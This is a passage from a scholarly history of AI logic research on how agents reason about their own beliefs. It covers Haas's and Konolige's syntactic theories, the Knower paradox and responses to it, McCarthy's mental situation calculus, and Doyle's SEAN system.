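A marked symbol such as `'number` stands for an operation that builds expressions. `'number` takes the expression `Mary` and produces the expression `number(Mary)`, and `'=` joins this to whatever expression *n* stands for. If *n* is the numeral 5766, the result is the sentence `number(Mary) = 5766`. The formula means that John knows some sentence that gives Mary's number as a numeral. If he knows only that she has a number, the `∃n` goes inside the quotation.

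Moore had drawn the same distinction by changing the order of "there is a number" and "in every situation". Haas's formula is stricter because it requires a numeral, and "six times thirty-one squared" is not one.

Other questions may need a different form of answer. Haas imagines that you and John are lost in a strange city. John asks whether you know where you are, and you say no. You telephone Mary, who needs to speak to John and asks whether you know where he is. You say yes and hand him the phone. "Right here" is enough for Mary's purpose, but it doesn't help you get back to the hotel. Haas concluded that to know what something is, one needs a description that contains the information required for the task at hand. He conceded that this fails when there is no task, as when someone asks in a conversation about politics who the Saudi oil minister is.

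### Konolige's two theories

Kurt Konolige of SRI International had already formalized a version of the syntactic theory in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multi-Agent Planning System* (1980). His group wanted to build computer agents that cooperate, so they were interested in actions that change what other agents believe, such as telling them something.

The main alternative was modal logic, where "believes that" is an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, not to the sentence's name. Rosenschein (1982), in *Research on Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, saw two limitations in this. Beliefs are no longer things one can refer to, so general statements about them, such as "everything John believes is true", cannot be expressed. Also, modal logic in its usual form implies that an agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs.

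Konolige used an object language, in which agents hold their beliefs, and a metalanguage, which describes the agents and names the sentences of the object language. Each agent starts from a base set of facts and rules and derives the rest of its beliefs from them. To show that John can infer something, one proves in the metalanguage that there is a proof of it from John's beliefs using his rules.

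One of Konolige's examples is the puzzle of the wise men. In its usual form, a king paints a white spot on the forehead of each of three wise men and tells them that at least one spot is white. Each can see the others' spots but not his own. The first says he does not know his colour, and so does the second. The third then announces that his own spot is white. If the third man's spot were not white, the second would have seen that and inferred from the first man's answer that his own was. To solve the puzzle, the third man has to reason about what the second could infer about the first.

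Haas objected that this nested reasoning makes Konolige's proofs far too long. Suppose John's proof has ten steps, and it takes five steps in the metalanguage to show that each one is correct. Then it takes 50 steps to show that John can find the proof, and 250 to show that someone else can show this. Haas preferred to have an agent simulate another agent by running its own theorem prover on the other agent's beliefs.

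He also thought that Konolige had only partly abandoned possible worlds. Konolige replaced them with sentences in his account of belief, but still used them to explain what an agent knows how to do. In Konolige's theory, a person knows what something is by having a standard name for it, which is a name that stands for the same thing in every possible world. "Six times thirty-one squared" fits that definition as well as "5766" does, so the problem with the telephone number returns.

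Four years later, Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, presented a theory in which an agent may be a poor reasoner, with an initial set of beliefs and a process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. For example, an agent may be able to use modus ponens but not argue by contradiction. If it believes that the line is silent whenever the telephone exchange is out of order, and hears that the line is not silent, it does not conclude that the exchange is working, as a complete reasoner would. Similarly, an agent can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

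To keep the theory simple, Konolige assumed that an agent applies its rules wherever it can, so it believes everything those rules can derive from the beginning. If the agent with the litmus paper can use modus ponens, it already believes that the solution is acid when its base set contains only the three sentences in the left column above. The model is good for predicting what somebody with limited abilities will believe after thinking a matter through. But it has no state in which the agent can draw a conclusion and has not yet drawn it, so it still gives a planner no reason to include an inference in a plan.

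### Haas's robot and its own mind

Haas described a robot that acts by executing programs, and some of the instructions operate on the robot's own beliefs. If the `prove` instruction succeeds, the robot adds the conclusion to its beliefs. Another instruction, `retrieve`, searches the robot's memory for a sentence of a given form. Both take time, and the robot records when it executed each one and for how long.

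Because the robot knows whether an instruction has returned a value, it can also find out what it does not know. If it tries to retrieve a sentence of the form "John's number is *n*", where *n* is a numeral, and gets nothing, it can reason that the search would have returned such a belief if it had one, so it does not know John's number. Other theories commonly assume that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. In Haas's theory the robot has to search its memory to find out what it believes, so `retrieve` is much like a sensing action directed at that memory.

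Some inferences in the theory are automatic rather than deliberate. When the robot acquires the belief "*p* and *q*", it also acquires the beliefs *p* and *q*. Haas allowed this because splitting up a sentence soon ends, and he required automatic inference to be limited in some such way.

Programs connect belief to planning. A robot knows how to do something if it knows which program to execute, and since programs are expressions too, it only needs the program's quoted name to know which one. The robot's program for calling Mary has to find each button by the digit printed on it, so one can infer that the robot cannot dial in a dark room. Moore and Konolige treated dialling as a single basic action, so they would have had to add light as a separate precondition.

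Haas wanted planners to reason about their own beliefs so that they could plan to acquire knowledge, either for its own sake or because a later action requires it. His theory lacked an account of planning, and he could not simply add the situation calculus to supply one, because the theory describes time by intervals. He wrote that if one replaced the intervals with situations, a program could "build plans involving perception, introspection, inference and physical actions". He called the replacement straightforward but did not carry it out, because he hoped for a planning theory based on intervals. His 1982 thesis is titled *Planning Mental Actions*, and he published a later version of the theory as *A syntactic theory of belief and action* (1986). In the 1983 report, he describes precisely what a mental action does to the robot's beliefs, but no example shows the robot choosing one for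 that effect.

Haas also departed from Konolige by letting his robot use a single language that can describe its own sentences. Konolige needed a new metalanguage for each further level of beliefs about beliefs, so no belief could refer to itself. Haas thought that ordinary beliefs refer to themselves all the time. If the robot retrieves its beliefs with a pattern-matching program, it needs a belief that describes how the program works, and it retrieves that belief with the same program, so the belief is among the things it describes. Haas acknowledged that using a single language leads to paradoxes that are not easy to avoid.

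### How a sentence can refer to itself

The diagonal lemma is a method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. It works in any theory that can name its own expressions and carry out simple operations on them, even if the theory has no special words such as "this sentence".

Let *d* be the operation that takes an expression containing the variable *x* and replaces *x* by the quoted name of the whole expression. Applied to

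*x* has five words

it produces

"*x* has five words" has five words

Now take any property F and apply *d* to the expression `F(d(x))`. The result is

`F(d("F(d(x))"))`

Call this sentence G. It attributes the property F to the thing that `d("F(d(x))")` stands for. But that thing is what one gets by applying *d* to `F(d(x))`, which is G. So G attributes F to itself. The lemma states that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence G for which the theory proves

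`G ↔ F("G")`

Ordinary arithmetic is enough for this, because one can assign a number to every expression, as Kurt Gödel did, and treat *d* as a calculation on those numbers.

If F means "is not true", G is the Liar, a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. Adding the principle `true("P") ↔ P` for every sentence P therefore makes any theory with a diagonal lemma contradictory. Haas got the same result without the lemma by letting *p* name the sentence `¬true(p)`, which his language allows.

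### The paradox of the Knower

Even principles about knowledge that are weaker than the principle about truth lead to paradox, as Kaplan and Montague (1960) discovered in *A paradox regained* when they analysed the surprise examination. In that puzzle, a teacher announces an examination for next week and adds that the students will not know the day in advance. The students reason that it cannot be on Friday, since they would know by Thursday evening, and then rule out Thursday and the other days in the same way. The philosopher Patrick Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes the result of the analysis as a purified form of this paradox. It no longer involves days of the week, only a sentence about whether somebody knows that very sentence.

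Let `K("P")` mean that the agent knows P. The derivation needs three assumptions:

- What the agent knows is true: `K("P") → P`.
- The agent knows this about itself: `K("K("P") → P")`.
- If Q follows from P by logic and elementary facts about expressions, then `K("P") → K("Q")`.

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that is true if and only if the agent does not know it. In a common form, the derivation then runs like this:

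| Step | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `G ↔ ¬K("G")` | The diagonal lemma |
| 2 | `K("G") → G` | What the agent knows is true |
| 3 | `¬K("G")` | If the agent knew G, G would be true by step 2, so by step 1 the agent would not know it |
| 4 | `G` | Steps 1 and 3 |
| 5 | `K("K("G") → G")` | The agent knows step 2 |
| 6 | `K("G")` | G follows from step 2, as steps 3 and 4 demonstrate, and the agent knows step 2 |

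Steps 3 and 6 contradict each other. Montague later showed that two assumptions are enough to produce a contradiction, namely that whatever has the property is true and that everything the theory proves has the property. The result applies to necessity as well as knowledge. He wrote in 1963 that if one treats necessity as a property of sentences, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed". *The knower's paradox and representational theories of attitudes* (Asher and Kamp, 1986) addresses the problem for theories in which the objects of belief are mental representations.

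The third assumption amounts to logical omniscience, which the syntactic theory rejects. An agent whose knowledge consists of stored sentences may store step 2 without drawing any conclusion from it. But this blocks step 6 only until the agent draws the conclusion. Let `K("P")` mean that the agent has stored P. At first the agent has not stored G, so G is true. Step 2 is also true, because its condition does not hold. The agent then derives G from step 2 and stores it. The theory about the agent contains no contradiction, but the agent has reached a false belief by valid reasoning from true premises, because storing G made it false. If G meant instead that the agent had not stored it by noon, an agent that derived it at one o'clock would still be right.

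The philosopher Charles Cross pointed out in 2001 that one can also restore the third assumption by defining what an agent "implicitly knows" as whatever follows from something it knows. Implicit knowledge satisfies the assumption however little the agent has worked out. If the agent also knows that everything it implicitly knows is true, the contradiction returns.

### The version for belief

Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief does not need the first assumption. Richmond Thomason showed in *A Note on Syntactical Treatments of Modality* (1980) that dropping it is not enough. Let `B("P")` mean that the agent believes P, and assume that:

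- the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and believes the elementary facts about expressions;
- if it believes P, it believes that it believes P;
- for every P, it believes "if I believe P, then P".

Let G be a sentence that is true if and only if the agent does not believe it. The agent believes steps 1 and 2 of the earlier derivation, with B in place of K, so by the same reasoning it comes to believe G. By the second assumption, it also believes that it believes G. But G implies that the agent does not believe G, so the agent believes that as well. Its beliefs are now contradictory, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it believes every sentence.

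This result is disastrous for the agent, but it does not make the theory about the agent contradictory. The third assumption seems like the one to give up. A modest person thinks that some of their beliefs are probably wrong, and Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory cannot prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the theory proves it. But an agent that plans its own inferences needs some instances of the assumption. If it plans to multiply six by thirty-one squared and dial the result, it relies on the belief that if it concludes that the product is a certain number, then the product is that number. This instance leads to no paradox. The paradox comes from assuming the principle for every sentence, including G.

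### Replies and what they cost

The oldest remedy, which the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for truth in the 1930s, is to divide the language into levels. A word such as "knows" then applies only to sentences of lower levels, so the sentence G cannot be formed. C. Anthony Anderson worked this out for knowledge in *The Paradox of the Knower* (1983), and Konolige's hierarchy of metalanguages has the same effect. McCarthy was similarly cautious in his formalism, where no situation may refer to itself.

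Levels exclude G, but they also exclude many harmless beliefs, such as the robot's belief about its pattern matcher. They also cause trouble when agents have beliefs about each other's beliefs. If Anne believes that most of Bill's beliefs about her beliefs are wrong, and Bill believes the same about Anne's beliefs about his, each belief would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

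Haas kept one language and the full principle about truth, and used an idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke to try to explain why a robot can do this safely. To find out whether "it is true that snow is white" is true, one checks whether "snow is white" is true, and for that one looks at snow. Such a sentence is grounded, because the checking comes to an end. The Liar is ungrounded, because checking it requires checking the Liar itself first, so the checking never ends. Haas proved that one can always interpret the word "true" so that the principle holds for all grounded sentences. Since ungrounded sentences are rare in practice, he considered it safe for the robot to use the principle. He added that ordinary people cannot resolve the Liar either, so a machine meant to be only as intelligent as they are need not resolve it.

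The proof is sound, but it gives the robot no way to recognize the dangerous cases. In an example that Haas based on Kripke, Joe Smith sees a distant sign by the road and remarks that the statement on it is true. When he gets closer, he reads that what Joe Smith said at that moment is false. The remark was ordinary, and only the sign's wording made it ungrounded, so a robot cannot detect the problem by inspecting the sentence. If its theorem prover ever uses an ungrounded instance, it may be able to prove anything, including that a bad plan will work.

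Jim des Rivières and Levesque restricted the principles themselves in *The Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* (1986). They noticed that Montague's comparison with modal logic was uneven, because the axioms of modal logic apply only to sentences that can be written in it, and G is not one of them. When Montague turned "knows" into a predicate, he applied the same axioms to all the sentences of a richer language. If they are applied only to translations of modal sentences, the theory is consistent whenever the original modal logic is. G still exists, but step 2 is no longer an axiom.

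This removes the contradiction while sacrificing little of what can be said about particular beliefs. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus pointed out in *Syntactical Treatments of Propositional Attitudes* (1998) that the permitted sentences include no general statements about beliefs, and they found a larger class of sentences, including some general ones, for which the axioms still cause no contradiction. The omission matters for planning because an agent that has not yet multiplied two numbers can foresee the outcome only in general terms, for instance by knowing that whatever sentence its method produces will be true.

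Donald Perlis changed the principle about truth instead of limiting where it applies. In *Languages with Self-Reference I* (1985), he replaced `true("P") ↔ P` by

`true("P") ↔ P*`

where P* is P with every "it is not true that Q" changed into "the negation of Q is true". For sentences that do not deny the truth of anything, P* is the same as P, so the principle works as before. For the Liar, it yields only that the Liar is true if and only if its negation is true. That is consistent as long as neither is true. The cost is an odd separation between asserting something and calling it true. If the Liar is not true, then what it states is correct, so one can assert the Liar but has to deny that it is true. Haas thanked Perlis for showing him that languages that describe themselves need not be inconsistent, and Perlis extended his approach to knowledge and belief in a second paper in 1988.

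Many logicians followed Montague's suggestion and went back to operators. If "knows that" attaches to a sentence and not to a name of a sentence, the diagonal lemma does not apply to it, because the lemma produces sentences about named expressions. Hilary Putnam likewise wrote in 1967 that necessity causes no paradox as long as one treats it as a connective. Using an operator does not require assuming that agents are logically omniscient. In Konolige's deduction model, the meaning of the belief operator depends on what an agent can derive from a list of sentences, not on possible worlds.

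With an operator, one can no longer refer to beliefs. The law about `infer(x,y)` at the beginning applies to any two sentences *x* and *y*, but with an operator one has to write it separately for each pair. It is also unclear what the action's arguments would be, since an action is done to a particular sentence.

Operators do not guarantee freedom from paradox either. Perlis showed in his second paper that the contradictions return if modal logic is given comparable means of self-reference. Grim (1993) also disputed the common view that operators avoid the Knower paradox. He constructed systems in which "knows" is an operator but some sentences encode others, and derived the paradox in them. Modal logic is normally safe because the rest of its language is too weak to describe its own sentences, but an agent that reasons about its own stored sentences and programs needs a language that can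 describe them.

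## McCarthy's mental situation calculus

Haas expected that a program could plan its own inferences if someone combined stored sentences with the situation calculus. McCarthy attempted this combination between 1985 and 1988, but only in unpublished drafts. Three are titled *Mental Situation Calculus*: notes from September 1985, notes written that November and December for an article, and an abstract from January 1986. The most detailed formulas are in *Mental situations*, which he wrote in late 1987 and was still adding to in March 1988.

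McCarthy's drafts contain open questions, half-finished formulas and undeveloped ideas. He sent the abstract to Joseph Halpern for a conference on knowledge, warning that the paper was "far from ready". He regretted that the planned article would mainly advocate an approach that he could not yet show to work.

### Beliefs, goals and their histories

A mental situation, which McCarthy often wrote as *ss*, includes what an agent believes, wants and intends, while an ordinary situation includes facts such as where the box is and whether the safe is open. `believes(p,ss)` means that the agent believes *p* in *ss*, and `goal(p,ss)` means that *p* is one of its goals. Mental events, such as deducing something, observing something, or setting or discharging a goal, lead from one mental situation to the next. Some of these events are actions, such as `tries-to-find(λx.p(x))`, which means trying to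 find something with the property *p*.

McCarthy explained in the article's notes why a list of beliefs would not be enough. His earlier work often represented knowledge by a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. STRIPS uses a finite set, so a program can delete a sentence, although the sentence may reappear if the remaining ones imply it. The reason maintenance systems that Jon Doyle introduced in 1978 also record why the program believes each sentence, so when a premise is removed, the system can also remove the conclusions that depend on it. McCarthy wanted to generalize this so that a mental situation could also contain goals, the time of an observation, or the fact that the agent has already tried something.

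He had two reasons for keeping these histories. In the abstract he suggested that nonmonotonic reasoning needs closer control than deduction because its conclusions are tentative, and that this control might have to depend on where a belief came from as well as on its content. He also wanted the agent to be able to plan its reasoning. According to the September notes, a planning program could find a sequence of mental actions that achieves a mental goal, such as finding a strategy for a physical goal. McCarthy and Hayes had this in mind in 1969 when they wrote that a strategy might be purely intellectual.

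### Running an inference

The basic unit in *Mental situations* is an occurrence of a sentence, meaning one entry in the agent's database. The following database is for the agent with the litmus paper, in a mental situation `S0`:

| Occurrence | Sentence | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| `P1` | `red(paper)` | observed |
| `P2` | `red(paper) → acid(solution)` | given at the start |
| `P3` | `closed(door)` | observed |

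The action `modus(P1,P2)` is the attempt to apply modus ponens to the first two entries. The rule applies, so the new situation

`S1 = result(modus(P1,P2), S0)`

contains a new occurrence, `P4`, of the sentence `acid(solution)`.

Suppose the agent now tries `modus(P3,P2)`. The rule does not apply, because `P2` requires the paper to be red and `P3` is about the door. The attempt still leads to a new situation, `S2 = result(modus(P3,P2), S1)`, which contains an occurrence `P5` of the sentence

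`fails(modus(P3,P2), S1)`

The agent can use `P5` as a premise. For example, if it has a rule against repeating failed inferences, it can conclude that it should not try this one again. `P5` belongs to `S2` but mentions only the earlier situation `S1`, so it does not involve the self-reference that McCarthy excluded.

He used occurrences because an agent may derive the same sentence in different ways. Suppose the agent also reads on the bottle that the solution is acid, and stores this as `P6`. The set `occurrences(acid(solution), s)` then has two members, `P4` and `P6`. If the agent finds out that the strip was red before anyone dipped it, it should withdraw `P4` and keep `P6`. A database that stored the bare sentence only once could not represent the difference. Doyle's systems could, but they kept the histories in a separate form. McCarthy wanted the histories to be sentences that the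 agent could reason with like any others. He did not write formulas for the last column of the table.

The formalism is also incomplete as a basis for planning. McCarthy described what `modus` adds to a situation but not what it leaves unchanged, so one cannot prove that `P1` is still there after the first inference. This is the frame problem again, and a successor state axiom of the kind Reiter published in 1991 would solve it. Under such an axiom, an occurrence is in the new situation if the action produced it, or if it was there before and the action did not delete it.

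The puzzle about foreseeing one's own conclusions also arises here, because a planner has to examine both sentences to know what `modus(P1,P2)` will produce. The 1985 action `tries-to-find` avoids this puzzle as Haas's `prove` instruction does, by specifying only what sort of thing the agent is looking for. However, McCarthy gave no axiom connecting trying to find something with finding it.

McCarthy first planned a program called R1, for "reasoner-1". A person would type commands such as `modus(P1,P2)`, and R1 would carry them out and keep track of the mental situations. He expected R1 to need many more commands to match EKL, an existing interactive theorem prover, but then to surpass it because R1's sentences could refer to earlier stages of the reasoning. The next program would issue the commands itself. He wanted it to be very simple, with the whole reasoning strategy stored as sentences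 in the mental situation.

### "Now", and the search for better situations

The situation calculus has names for past, future and merely hypothetical situations, and treats them all alike. An agent that is reasoning also has to know which one it is in. In December 1985 McCarthy proposed a term `now` and a sentence such as

`now = result(e1, S0)`

which identifies the current mental situation as the one that event `e1` produced. He specified that "non-logical means" would update this sentence, because deduction cannot. If the agent kept `now = S0` and derived `now = S1`, it would have to conclude that `S0` and `S1` were the same situation. Some part of the program has to remove the old sentence and put in the new one. The Advice Taker had lacked this step, so the man was still at his desk after he had walked to the car.

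McCarthy imagined a theorem prover with a "now preference strategy", which would prefer inferences that involve the current situation. He ended the entry by asking how the non-logical update would work, but did not answer. The September notes add that while someone thinks about a chess move, background events change the physical situation but not the one the player is thinking about. A single `now` may therefore not be enough.

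To choose its next mental action, the agent looks for one that improves its mental situation. Computer scientists call this method hill climbing, because it resembles finding a summit by always stepping uphill. McCarthy wrote the rule in what he called "very pseudo prolog", after the logic programming language Prolog. The arrow means "if":

`fa(s,a) ← better(result(a,s), s)`

`better(s1,s2) ← better(s1,s2,aspect) ∧ ¬worse(s1,s2)`

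To choose an action in situation *s*, the agent looks for one whose result is better than *s*. A situation is better than another if it is better in some aspect and not worse in any. A situation may count as worse merely because the agent has failed to prove something. McCarthy's example is failing to prove that nothing is coming along the railway tracks, including the other tracks.

When a line of thought fails, the agent should not return to the mental situation it was in before it had the idea. Suppose it tries to guess the combination of a safe from the owner's birthday, and this does not work. If it went back to the earlier mental situation, it would no longer know that the idea fails. It would have the same beliefs and options as before, so it would choose the birthday again and repeat this forever. McCarthy concluded that the reasoner "must accept the disappointment and go on from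 there".

The rule for `better` also causes difficulties. If the time spent thinking counts as an aspect, every inference makes the situation worse in that aspect, so the rule forbids them all. If time does not count, the agent has no reason to prefer a short argument to a long one. McCarthy also hoped that mental actions could be so elementary that only a few would be possible in any situation, so the agent could generate them all and choose the best. Actions like `modus(P1,P2)` are elementary, but the agent can attempt one for every ordered pair of occurrences, which gives it about a million choices when the database has a thousand sentences. He also considered having the agent perform the first action it generates that makes any improvement, which would take less computation.

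### Physical actions as mental actions

In the article notes, McCarthy treated a physical action in a plan as a special kind of mental action, one that leads to the conclusion that the agent has carried it out. Most attempts to formalize mental actions go the other way, starting from physical actions and extending the theory to the mind. In McCarthy's approach, turning a key adds "I have turned the key" to the agent's mental situation, just as an inference adds its conclusion. A single search for better mental situations can therefore cover both thinking and acting. He wanted the agent to keep its ability to solve physical problems directly, so it makes any obviously good physical move without further thought.

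A plan to open a safe with a key can fail if the key snaps. McCarthy left it to background routines to check for such failures and interrupt the agent. His proposal accounts for the agent's record of what it has done, but whether the safe opens doesn't depend on what the agent has concluded. A planner still needs the ordinary law about keys and safes to predict whether it will open.

A later draft, *Mental Objects in the Blocks World* (1990), puts mental and physical actions into one situation that has a mental and a physical part. An agent that wants to build a tower first designs it. The action `declare(x,tower)` makes a previously undescribed object *x* count as a tower, with no location, blocks or physical existence. `include(y,x)` then makes block *y* part of the design without moving it. When the design is complete, the agent moves real blocks until the tower exists. This is the clearest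 example in McCarthy's drafts of mental actions whose effects have simple axioms. However, Leora Morgenstern pointed out to him that the treatment involves neither knowledge nor belief, so it does not help with inference.

### Observing one's own mind

McCarthy began arguing for machine introspection shortly before the drafts. In *If consciousness didn't exist, we'd have to invent it* (1985), he claimed that a robot living among people would need beliefs about its own wants, beliefs and purposes, expressed in the same language it uses for those of others. It would also need to observe its mental state directly to learn from experience.

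McCarthy returned to this in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of a book in which the physicist Roger Penrose argued that artificial minds would require new physics. McCarthy replied by sketching a robot with a region of memory he called its consciousness. The robot can reason only with sentences in this region. New conclusions enter it and push some older sentences out into main memory. Retrieving a sentence from main memory is then a mental action with a definite effect, and an inference has the precondition that its premises are in consciousness. The robot should also be able to keep a journal of its thoughts, observe how it arrived at its beliefs, and answer questions such as "Why don't I believe P?"

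In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), McCarthy returned to his earlier proposal and wrote that a straightforward way to formalize self-awareness is a mental situation calculus in which the agent can observe some of the fluents. `Holds(Hungry,s)` means that the agent is hungry in mental situation *s*. `Hungry` is an object in this notation, so the agent can compare it with `Thirsty` or `Bored`.

McCarthy thought that awareness of being aware was of little use by itself. He expected more from sentences of the form "if X happens, I will be aware of Y", such as

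`Knows(Machine, ∀s'(LowBattery(s') → Aware(LowBattery(s'))), s)`

The machine knows that whenever its battery is low, it will be aware of this. If it observes that it is not aware of a low battery, it can infer that the battery is not low. A machine that knows its sensor is broken cannot draw this conclusion.

McCarthy also wanted programs to detect when their reasoning was going badly. For example, the theorem prover SNARK might detect that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent lemmas. One program could also monitor another, detect redundant intermediate results, and restart it with limits on the sentences it may generate.

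### Concluding that one does not know

A robot that needs to call Mary but doesn't know her number should stop thinking and look in the directory. To decide this, it has to conclude that further thought won't help. McCarthy considered this ability essential, writing in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995) that a robot will often have to recognize that it cannot answer a question from memory and must look elsewhere. In *A Lot of Concepts*, he explained that the mental situation calculus lets an agent reach this conclusion because the agent can observe its own mental situation up to the present.

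The robot can fairly easily establish that its database contains no sentence giving Mary's number, by searching it. Establishing that no series of inferences would produce such a sentence is much harder. McCarthy explained why in the review of Penrose. If a set of beliefs is contradictory, every sentence follows from it, including "Mary's number is 5766". To prove that this sentence does not follow, the robot would therefore have to prove that its beliefs are consistent. But Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

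McCarthy's solution was for the robot to prove only that *if* its beliefs are consistent, they do not imply that Mary's number is 5766. Gödel had proved a similar conditional result in 1940, showing that if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain so when one adds the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. McCarthy expected the cases that matter in artificial intelligence to be much simpler than Gödel's.

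The question of whether Bill Clinton is sitting right now, which *Towards realistic autocognitive inference* credits to McCarthy, can illustrate this. Suppose the robot's only beliefs about posture are that everyone is either sitting or standing and that nobody is doing both. If it had a proof that Clinton is sitting, it could swap the words "sitting" and "standing" throughout the proof. The premises would still follow from its beliefs, because swapping the words doesn't change what those beliefs mean, so the result would be a proof that Clinton is standing. Its beliefs would then imply that he is both sitting and standing, which contradicts the belief that nobody is doing both. So if the robot's beliefs are consistent, there is no proof that he is sitting, and by the same argument there is no proof that he is standing. If the robot also knew that Anne was sitting, it would have to swap the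 words only where they apply to Clinton.

To act on this conclusion, the robot still has to assume that its beliefs are consistent. This seems reasonable, because an agent with contradictory beliefs could not trust any of its plans anyway. The robot can add the assumption to its beliefs, but the enlarged set also cannot prove its own consistency.

The more serious limitation is that someone or something has to find the right exchange of words. In the earlier example, the safe's combination is the larger prime factor of 8051. This follows from what the agent knows, so a consistent agent will never find a proof that it doesn't. No general procedure can determine what follows in first-order logic, so an agent may find neither the answer nor a proof that the answer doesn't follow, and will need some other reason to stop searching.

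Lenhart Schubert (2005) proposed a simpler test in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*. His agent has a procedure, ASK, that retrieves beliefs and may do a limited amount of computation, but always finishes. If the agent runs ASK on a sentence and it returns no, the agent concludes that it does not know the sentence. Asked whether 76543 is prime, the agent can reply that it does not yet know, think for a while, and then report that the number is prime.

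This avoids Gödel's theorem because the agent claims only that one particular procedure has failed. But the example also shows that such a failure is no reason to stop thinking. Schubert's test is enough to find out what the agent currently knows, but the agent needs McCarthy's harder proof to be sure that it has to get information from outside.

Schubert also warned against assuming that something is false because one cannot derive it. A robot that did this might conclude that nobody telephoned when it had been out of earshot. He preferred to make the robot's assumptions about its own knowledge explicit. For example, the robot can assume that if the phone rings while the robot is awake and within earshot, it will hear the ring and remember it for several days. If it was awake and within earshot but does not remember a call, it can conclude that there was none. McCarthy's machine can reason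 about its battery in the same way.

### What McCarthy did not supply

Schubert considered McCarthy's work on robot consciousness unique in treating concretely and formally how an agent can reason about its own internal states. But McCarthy never produced a full set of axioms. In 2004 he listed a few useful mental actions, such as deciding on an intention or dropping one, and added that there are many more and that "we need axioms describing their effects".

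McCarthy recommended the formalism in *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus* (2002) for this purpose, and it has some of the necessary parts. It includes axioms that state when an event will occur, which could determine an agent's next thought from its current mental situation. But one of McCarthy's examples omits the thinking. A traveller takes the low road to Scotland if it gets him there sooner than the high road, and the high road otherwise. The formula compares the two arrival times directly, though McCarthy remarked that an actual person would go through mental events to calculate them. The formalism can also make an event depend on past situations, as when George has to remember that a room was stuffy a moment ago. McCarthy noted that this leaves open whether the information is in George's memory.

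McCarthy did not report a working program either. In the 1995 abstract of *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, he wrote that programs with the kind of consciousness he described did not yet exist, although some had components of it. In a revision dated 2002, he still wrote that programs with much introspective consciousness did not exist. Other researchers built agents that treat reasoning steps as actions, but they used their own formalisms.

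McCarthy had reported no progress in *Mental situations* on the declarative account of heuristics, and his work on it also remained limited to examples. One is finding an airport through which a person in Monterey can get to Denver within four hours, including the drive. Another, which he described in 1982 and again in 2004, is colouring a map of the United States with four colours so that no neighbouring states match. California has only three neighbours, so a colour will be left for it however the other states are coloured, and one can postpone it to the end. With California off the map, Arizona has only three neighbours left and can be postponed too. One can postpone every state in this way, then colour them all in reverse order without undoing a choice.

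McCarthy called postponing a goal a mental action but did not write an axiom for it. In the notation of his drafts, one could write

`goal(colour(x),s) ∧ neighbours-left(x,s) < 4 → better(result(postpone(x),s), s)`

where `neighbours-left` counts the neighbours that the agent has not yet postponed. An agent with this sentence, and with axioms for what postponing does to the map, could infer the strategy for itself. Such a sentence is easy to find for maps because simple arithmetic guarantees that postponing a state does no harm. In everyday planning there is rarely such a guarantee, and McCarthy had no general sentences about what makes one mental situation better than another.

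## Agent systems that treat reasoning as action

Researchers who designed agents that treat reasoning as action had to decide what counts as an action, what makes the agent start an inference, and whether the agent can reason about the inferences it has made. Their answers differ a good deal, even where they describe the basic idea in almost the same words.

### Doyle's program and its model of itself

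The earliest of these designs appeared in Doyle's MIT thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980), five years before McCarthy's drafts. The thesis treats reasoning as a kind of action, so that a program can use its reasoning to decide which inferences to make. Doyle argued that some inferences deserve as much thought as other actions, because people usually communicate facts without saying what to infer from them, and a program that infers indiscriminately gets lost in the search.

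Doyle's program, SEAN, has a theory named ME, which contains statements about SEAN's own concepts, beliefs, desires, intentions and past actions. These statements are all in one language, so SEAN can reason about them as it reasons about anything else.

When SEAN infers Q from P, it records that it took this step. Doyle calls this record, rather than P, the reason for Q. SEAN believes Q only as long as it has a valid reason for Q. If it later decides that the step was a mistake in the circumstances, it adds another reason that defeats the first. An agent could do this on learning that its litmus paper was already red before the test. SEAN also holds each of these records as an explicit belief, as McCarthy later wanted for the histories in his mental situations.

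Most of SEAN's inferences, however, are not deliberate. Some of its skills are plans, which it carries out through explicit intentions. Others are primitives, ordinary LISP procedures that run without forming any intentions. The primitives take the vast majority of the steps, and Doyle describes the records they leave as records of the program's "unconscious" inferences. SEAN decides to start a procedure, the procedure draws many conclusions, and SEAN can examine them afterwards.

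SEAN finds a suitable procedure by searching a library of statements that link each kind of aim to the plans and primitives that serve it. A plan can also have a specification of its effects, such as "if P holds before the plan, Q holds after it". An agent could use such specifications to predict what a piece of reasoning will achieve, but Doyle reserved them for hypothetical reasoning and for analysing and repairing plans, and SEAN does not use them in normal operation. It considers a line of reasoning because the library lists it under the right aim, without first proving that it will work.

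Reasoning about which inference to make threatens to lead to an endless regress. Doyle's most careful interpreter, TORPID, shows how he stopped it. TORPID is itself a plan with these steps:

1. Form intentions from desires.
2. Collect the intentions that SEAN could work on now.
3. Choose one of them.
4. Find methods for carrying it out.
5. Choose a method.
6. Mark the intention as active.
7. Carry it out.
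8. Continue, normally by starting again.

Because each step is an intention, SEAN could deliberate about any of them, but something still has to carry them out, and a short LISP program called MICRO-TORPID does this. It goes through roughly the same steps with the default choices built in, works only on intentions that come from TORPID, and does not deliberate. The regress therefore ends in a procedure that runs without a prior decision to run it.

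### Deciding by argument

When SEAN does deliberate, it collects options and looks for relevant policies. A policy is an intention to reason in a certain way when making certain decisions. It can supply a new option, a reason for or against an option, or a reason against another reason.

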